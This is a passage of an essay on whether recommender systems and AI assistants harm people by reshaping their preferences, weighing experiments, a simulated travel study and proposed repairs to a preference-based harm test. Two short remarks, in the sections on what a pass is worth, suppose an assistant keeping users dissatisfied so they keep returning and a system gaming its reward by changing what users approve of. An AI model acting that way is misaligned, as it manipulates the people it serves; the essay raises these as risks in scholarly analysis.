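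Using the apps less improved people's well-being slightly. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, but had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse cost each person about $4.62 over three weeks, and point out that people can use something more than they would like and still benefit greatly from it.

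### Size, persistence and reversibility

We can use the television experiments to estimate how much false ratings could change our viewer's preferences. If we halve his starting values to fit a five-star scale, he gives documentaries 3 stars and clips 2. In those experiments, each extra star in the displayed prediction raised people's own ratings by about 0.17 to 0.23 stars. A dishonest service could at most display 1 star for documentaries and 5 for clips, a total error of five stars. If the effect stayed proportional for errors that large, the gap between his two ratings would shift by 0.9 to 1.2 stars, which is about enough to make him indifferent. That is far short of the 9 to 2 in favour of clips that we assumed after a year of watching them.

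A year of viewing could well change preferences more than a number on a screen does, but seven weeks of X's algorithm also had a small average effect. A small average effect can still include a large change in a few people. The difference of 5.5 percentage points in views about the Trump investigations means the algorithm changed the answers of at least one person in eighteen, and it may have had no effect on most of the rest. A welfare judgement concerns a particular person, so a small average does not rule out a case like the viewer's, though it does suggest that his complete reversal of taste is unusual.

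AI assistants might influence people more than feeds do, or less. We cannot infer from the small shifts of opinion in *Beyond One-Way Influence* what years with the same assistant would do. The sitcom experiment gives some reason for concern, because people followed the prediction only when they had no particular reason to doubt the system, and someone who has relied on an assistant for years will probably trust it. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much people want to use an assistant separately from how much they enjoy it. A single question about satisfaction would not reveal that someone wants a thing without enjoying it, as Parfit's addict does when she wants her injection every morning but gets no pleasure from it.

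The payment experiment is the most informative about persistence because measurement continued after the payments ended. The effect fell from 19 minutes a day in one three-week period to 12 in the next. If it kept falling at that rate, it would drop below two minutes after another twelve weeks. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that the habit fades over months once people are free to return to their old ways. The result is less informative about someone who never stops using the apps and so keeps renewing the habit.

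Whether a change is reversible also depends on who would have to reverse it. A company can stop displaying false ratings or switch off an algorithm, but the accounts that people on X had begun to follow stayed in their feeds until they chose to remove them. Someone who regrets following an activist can unfollow in a few seconds, but a person who has come to enjoy the posts has no reason to, regardless of how he first came to see them.

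## Whether the test for harmful recommendations survives

If someone asked the man who now enjoys the activist's posts whether X's algorithm had harmed him, he would probably say no. By the test for harmful recommendations, his answer nearly settles the matter. A critic of the test could argue as follows:

1. The test judges a recommendation by what the person ultimately prefers.
2. The system that makes the recommendation also produces what he ultimately prefers.
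3. So the system can make any recommendation pass.
4. A test that any recommendation can pass is no test of harm.

Economists have a similar worry about public policy. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016), writing about climate policy, point out that a policy that shapes preferences also shapes the standard economists use to evaluate it. The critic goes further and claims that a system can change the standard so much that anything would pass.

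The critic's opening premise only restates the test, but her argument needs "ultimately prefers" to mean what the person prefers after the recommendation. A service can't produce the preferences a viewer had before it began. Someone who judges by those starting preferences can therefore answer her about the first year of clips, when the viewer still favoured documentaries by 6 to 4, but not once the service has been running for a while.

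### Influence is not control

Whether a system "produces" a preference depends on the baseline we choose. Carroll and colleagues compare how a person's preferences are likely to develop under the system with how they would be likely to develop if it did nothing. Any difference in those probabilities counts as influence. By that definition nearly every recommender influences its users, so the critic's second premise is true if "produces" means only "influences". But it doesn't follow that any recommendation can pass the test.

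Suppose a year of clips can shift anyone's taste towards clips by at most 3 points. A man who starts out preferring documentaries by 2 points will end up preferring clips by 1, and the clips will pass the test. His sister, who starts out preferring documentaries by 5 points, will still prefer them by 2, so the test will correctly class the clips as harmful to her. The service in the two-feed example has a much stronger effect. It moved the viewer by 9 points, from preferring documentaries by 2 to preferring clips by 7. The effects researchers have measured look more like those of the weaker service.

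Influence may also work only in some directions. In a theoretical model that Facebook (2021) describes, users drift slightly towards recommendations that already suit them and away from those that don't. If this is true of people, a service that keeps showing a man something he dislikes will only make him dislike it more. The drift is an assumption of the model rather than a finding, and the model is meant to work out when a recommender amplifies slight drifts into large ones. A system might still change his tastes gradually by showing him a series of programmes, each only a little different from the last.

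Some wants are harder to influence than others. A man who watches clips until two in the morning will be tired the next day however much he loves them, and he will probably still dislike being tired. But the clips could still pass the test, because the service may lead him to value them more than he dislikes the tiredness.

A system can also hold people's attention without winning their approval. Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, cites Mozilla's RegretsReporter project, which found that YouTube's algorithm was disproportionately responsible for the videos people regretted watching, including conspiracy theories and violent footage. But, like the experiment with time limits, a study of regrets misses the people who came to approve of what the system showed them.

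### What a pass is worth

The critic's last premise depends on the word "can". Even if some recommenders can defeat the test, it is still worth using if most recommenders can't. But the more recommenders can defeat it, the less we learn when it finds no harm.

Suppose we treat preferences as evidence of welfare, and a recommendation is bad for 50 viewers and good for another 50, 5 of whom regret it anyway. If the service wins over a fifth of the viewers harmed, 55 people approve of the recommendation, and 10 of them, or 18 percent, were harmed. If it wins over four fifths, 85 people approve, and 40 of them, or 47 percent, were harmed. That is close to the 50 percent harmed among all viewers, so a viewer's approval is now almost no evidence of whether the recommendation was good for them. Regret is still better evidence, because 10 of the 15 people who regret the recommendation were harmed.

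So the test can still catch harm even when passing it is weak evidence that a recommendation was harmless. If a man dislikes what he got after a year of pressure to like it, his dislike is fairly good evidence of harm. Dislike is less reliable in some cases, such as Bykvist's married man, who prefers whichever life he doesn't have. An assistant could also conceivably keep its users dissatisfied so that they go on asking it for help, and the system would then have produced their regret just as it produced the clip lover's enthusiasm.

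Using the test to train a system could also make the test less reliable, because a system rewarded for its users' later approval can increase its reward by changing what they approve of.

The test still fails for someone who thinks welfare consists in satisfying preferences, because the calculation requires a separate fact about which viewers the service harmed. That person can reply only that complete control over preferences is rare, and that where it exists, a person's welfare does depend on his preferences, however the system changes them.

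### The second year of clips

In the two-feed example, the second year is the hardest for the test. The viewer now values clips at 9 and documentaries at 2. Suppose another year of clips would leave these values unchanged, while a year of documentaries would leave him valuing clips at 8 and documentaries at 4, the same values as the man who watched clips first in the example about Mill's judges.

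His starting preferences now favour clips by 9 to 2, and his resulting preferences favour clips whichever feed he gets. A designer who asks for his approval before and after the year will get it both times. Pettigrew's average gives clips a score of 9 whatever the weights, while documentaries score 4 − 2*w*, which is never more than 4. These methods disagreed in the first year, when some of them favoured documentaries. They all favour clips in the second year because of what the service did in the first.

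Terlazzo's distinction suggests that the test's finding of no harm may be correct about what the service should show him now but wrong about the two years as a whole. To judge the two years, we have to go back to the 6 and the 4, and consider the documentary lover he might have been.

The result therefore depends on when the evaluation begins. Suppose, as before, that his taste takes three months to change. If an auditor judges each month by what he preferred at the start of it, clips fail in January, February and March and pass every month after, so an auditor who arrives in April will find nothing wrong. She could instead judge every month by his taste before the first recommendation, which would restore the original 6 to 4. But she couldn't do this for a girl who has watched recommended videos since she was three, because the girl had no settled taste before they began.

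### Whether recommender research can say which preferences count

Khosrowi and Beck argue that people who build recommenders have no theory of which preferences matter for welfare, so an auditor may not be able to rely on them for one. Recommenders are usually justified on the grounds that users are better off when they get what they prefer. Khosrowi and Beck consider this justification defective because research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. They argue that most of this research has no explicit theory and instead alludes to economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have since discredited. They also question whether recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare, and they outline a research programme across several disciplines to supply the missing theory.

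Their criticism counts heavily against a company that applies the test using its click records, but less against the test itself, which at least distinguishes clicks from what a person ultimately prefers. But the test is similarly incomplete until someone defines "ultimately", and defining it won't be enough, because the clip lover's preference might be informed, endorsed on reflection and still a product of the feed. Economists already have formal ways to evaluate policies that change preferences. According to VoxEU's *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous*, recent contributions offer several precise methods "with differing conclusions".

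Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, try to measure harm directly. They study recommendations of places to go, where a bad suggestion can mean a wasted journey as well as a dull evening. We can't observe the evening a real traveller would have had without the recommendation, so they built a simulated city with 250 travellers. Each trip is worth the enjoyment of the activity minus the time and money spent on travel, plus a random amount. The simulation runs for 60 days, and the recommenders learn from feedback for the first 59. Uğurel and Yabe then compare the last day with a matched run in which the same travellers had no recommender.

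This is close to the test for harmful recommendations, except that a formula replaces the traveller's own judgement. Ordinary recommenders raised the average value of a trip from 0.052 to 0.089, but they left 39.7 percent of travellers worse off than in the matched run and 43.8 percent better off. Uğurel and Yabe then made the system withhold any suggestion predicted to fall too far short of the best option. The share of travellers harmed fell to 31.3 percent, a reduction of about a fifth. They report a reduction of roughly 30 percent in their conclusion, but only a hypothetical recommender with perfect information about people's tastes achieved that. It still harmed 27.8 percent of travellers, partly because it did not account for traffic.

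These percentages show that a recommender can help people on average while harming a large minority. They don't measure how often real recommendations do harm, because the travellers are invented, as Uğurel and Yabe acknowledge. The measure gives a clear answer because the same formula values both runs. Travellers who accept recommendations become somewhat more willing to accept others, but the formula has no term for a recommendation that changes what they enjoy.

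Suppose one of them did change. At first he gets 5 from an evening at a nearby café, which costs him 1 in travel, and 7 from a concert across town, which costs him 4. The café is better for him by 4 to 3. After 59 days of concert recommendations he gets 10 from a concert and only 3 from the café. The harm measure could now give any of these results:

| Tastes used to value the evenings | Concert | Café | Effect of recommending the concert |
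|---|---|---|---|
| Those he had at first | 3 | 4 | Worse by 1 |
| Those he has after 59 days | 6 | 2 | Better by 4 |
| Those he has in each run | 6 | 4 | Better by 2 |

The measure as Uğurel and Yabe define it would give the last result and count him among those the recommender helped, since it subtracts what he gets in one run from what he gets in the other. But this subtraction compares two sets of tastes on a common scale, which his preferences can't supply, as Broome showed. The measure would still be reliable where a recommendation makes someone travel further for an evening he enjoys less by both his old and new tastes.

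### Repairing the test

Someone who wants to keep the test could change which preferences it relies on, add a condition about how they arose, or stop relying on preferences for part of the judgement. The second year of clips shows how five such changes to the test differ.

| Repair | Result for the second year of clips | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline the system has not touched | Harm, if he would still prefer documentaries by 6 to 4 | The viewer as he would have been |
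| Preferences about how his preferences may change | Depends on what he accepted before the first year | The viewer at an earlier date |
| Limits on the means of influence | Depends on how the service won him over | The viewer, provided the service kept to the limits |
| Sugden's opportunity criterion | No objection, if he could still find documentaries | The viewer, about what to watch |
| A standard partly independent of preference | Depends on what else the clips did to his life | The viewer and whoever sets the standard |

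#### A baseline the system has not touched

Carroll and colleagues' natural-shifts objective judges a system by the preferences a person would have had without it. A commenter on *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, who helped develop the idea, claims only that the objective limits the damage a system can do, by stopping it from driving people into states they would otherwise have judged bad. He admits that the objective is hard to compute and may rule out beneficial changes.

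This repair handles the second year better than any other preference-based repair, because the service can't improve its result by running longer. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues for a related approach, in which designers explicitly build systems to avoid undesirable shifts.

It is hard to find out what a person would have preferred without the recommendations. A company could withhold them from a random group of users and see what they come to like. If 70 percent of the group preferred documentaries, the company would learn something about its users in general, but not whether our viewer would have been in the 70 percent. Recommendations could also still influence the group, because its members would have friends who use the service and would probably see recommendations elsewhere.

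The repair also doesn't let the viewer judge for himself, because it puts a hypothetical man's preferences ahead of his own love of clips.

#### Preferences about change itself

We could instead ask people how they are willing to be changed, and judge recommendations by their answers. At the start, the viewer might say that he wouldn't mind coming to love clips if he had tried both and liked clips better, but that he would mind if it happened because the service showed him nothing else. By that standard, the first year of clips harmed him, however much he loves them now. If he had said that he didn't care how his tastes developed, the clips would not count as harmful.

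The essay *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change* likewise treats a change in someone's values as illegitimate if that person could not determine it or correct its course. A service could make correction easier by reminding a viewer of what he used to watch and offering to take him back to it. The timing would matter a great deal, because he might well accept in February, while he still preferred documentaries, but would probably not take the offer seriously by December.

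For the same reason, the service would have to collect these preferences early, and many people have never formed any. A preference about change can also be a poor guide to the value of experiences the person hasn't had. Someone who at twenty wants never to become religious, or never to stop being religious, may have good reasons to change his mind at forty. If we hold him to his earlier wish, we judge his welfare by a preference he no longer has, but if we let him revise it, the service may have influenced the revision.

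#### Limits on the means of influence

A regulator could restrict how a service influences people without considering what they end up preferring. She might forbid it to deceive them, conceal why it shows them something, or hide the alternatives. Machidon describes the European Union's Digital Services Act as a partial example. Since August 2023, the Act has required large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks, including those to mental health and children, and it provides for independent audits. He complains that current rules mostly concern transparency and risk assessment and don't make platforms change the designs that keep people watching.

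Such limits would still apply in the second year, and they don't require anyone to decide whether clips are worse than documentaries. But it is hard to decide which means to forbid. *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change* objects to firms that steer people by choosing the order of recommendations, but every list has some order. The commenter replies that profit is not the root of the problem, because even a wholly benevolent firm would not know which changes to count as legitimate.

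More importantly, limiting how a service may influence people doesn't establish whether anyone was harmed. A service might explain honestly that it shows clips because they keep people watching, offer a documentary beside each one, and still turn a man into someone who gets less out of life. Under the repair, his own judgment of his tastes is final as long as the service acquired its influence fairly, which makes the repair a good rule for companies but not a test of harm.

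#### Sugden's opportunity criterion

Fumagalli reports that several economists want to base their judgements on people's opportunities instead of on how well people's preferences are satisfied. Sugden, the most prominent of them, thinks roughly that it is in people's interest to be able to get whatever they may turn out to want, even if their wants are unstable or inconsistent. A set of options that contains everything in another set and something more offers more opportunity whatever anyone's tastes are, so a service can't improve its score by changing people's tastes.

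But a service that offers only clips and one that offers only documentaries each lack something the other has, so the criterion doesn't rank them. It does rank a service that offers both above either one. Most real services offer both, since a recommender usually changes the order of a catalogue without removing anything from it. The viewer could always search for a documentary, so his opportunities stayed intact while his taste changed. We might count a programme as available only if he could find it within a minute, but we would then have to justify that time limit.

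Thoma (2020) thinks Sugden's criticism of economists who look for latent preferences doesn't justify such a radical proposal. She may be right, but tastes that change permanently, and not just with the context of a choice, give a separate and perhaps stronger reason to look at opportunities. Even so, Sugden lets the viewer make the final decision about what to watch by declining to judge whether watching it was good for him.

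#### A standard partly independent of preference

The remaining repair is to accept that preferences alone can't settle whether a recommendation is harmful. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who correct preferences have accepted this without admitting it. Their corrections require decisions that can't be derived from a ranking of options. An economist who relies only on fully informed preferences has to decide what counts as full information, and one who excludes choices made under addiction has to decide which conditions to exclude.

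Edelman and colleagues propose that designers represent people's values with what they call thick models of value. Such a model would record why someone cares about a thing and how it fits with the rest of what he cares about, so that a system could tell friendship from compulsive scrolling. They compare it to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence without telling anyone what to say. They concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical. It would help with the viewer who scrolls at one in the morning against his better judgement, but less with the clip lover, who can explain at length what he values in clips and whose reasons the feed may also have shaped.

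Measuring happiness may not avoid such disputes. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) raises the possibility that institutions shape both people's lives and the aspirations by which they judge them. Letting everyone vote on the standard doesn't remove the problem either. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that somebody must first decide what people will vote on, and that no method of combining their preferences is free of value judgements.

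Any outside standard therefore takes some authority away from the person, but not necessarily all of it. We could let his preferences decide wherever Carroll and colleagues would find an unambiguous improvement, such as the sharper picture, and use the outside standard only when his possible preferences conflict. For the two feeds, we would look at things like his sleep, friendships and ability to concentrate. For the second year, his possible preferences would have to include those he could have had if the service had started differently. Otherwise, the clips would pass the test as before.

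If the clips made him lose an hour's sleep a night and most of his friends, we could say they harmed him even though he disagrees. His own view would no longer settle what is good for him, but he could still decide what he does, because a regulator can act on this judgement by making demands of the company without taking anything away from him. If the two feeds left him equally well rested, sociable and alert, a standard independent of his preferences would give us no reason to prefer either, and we might have to accept that neither feed was worse for him.
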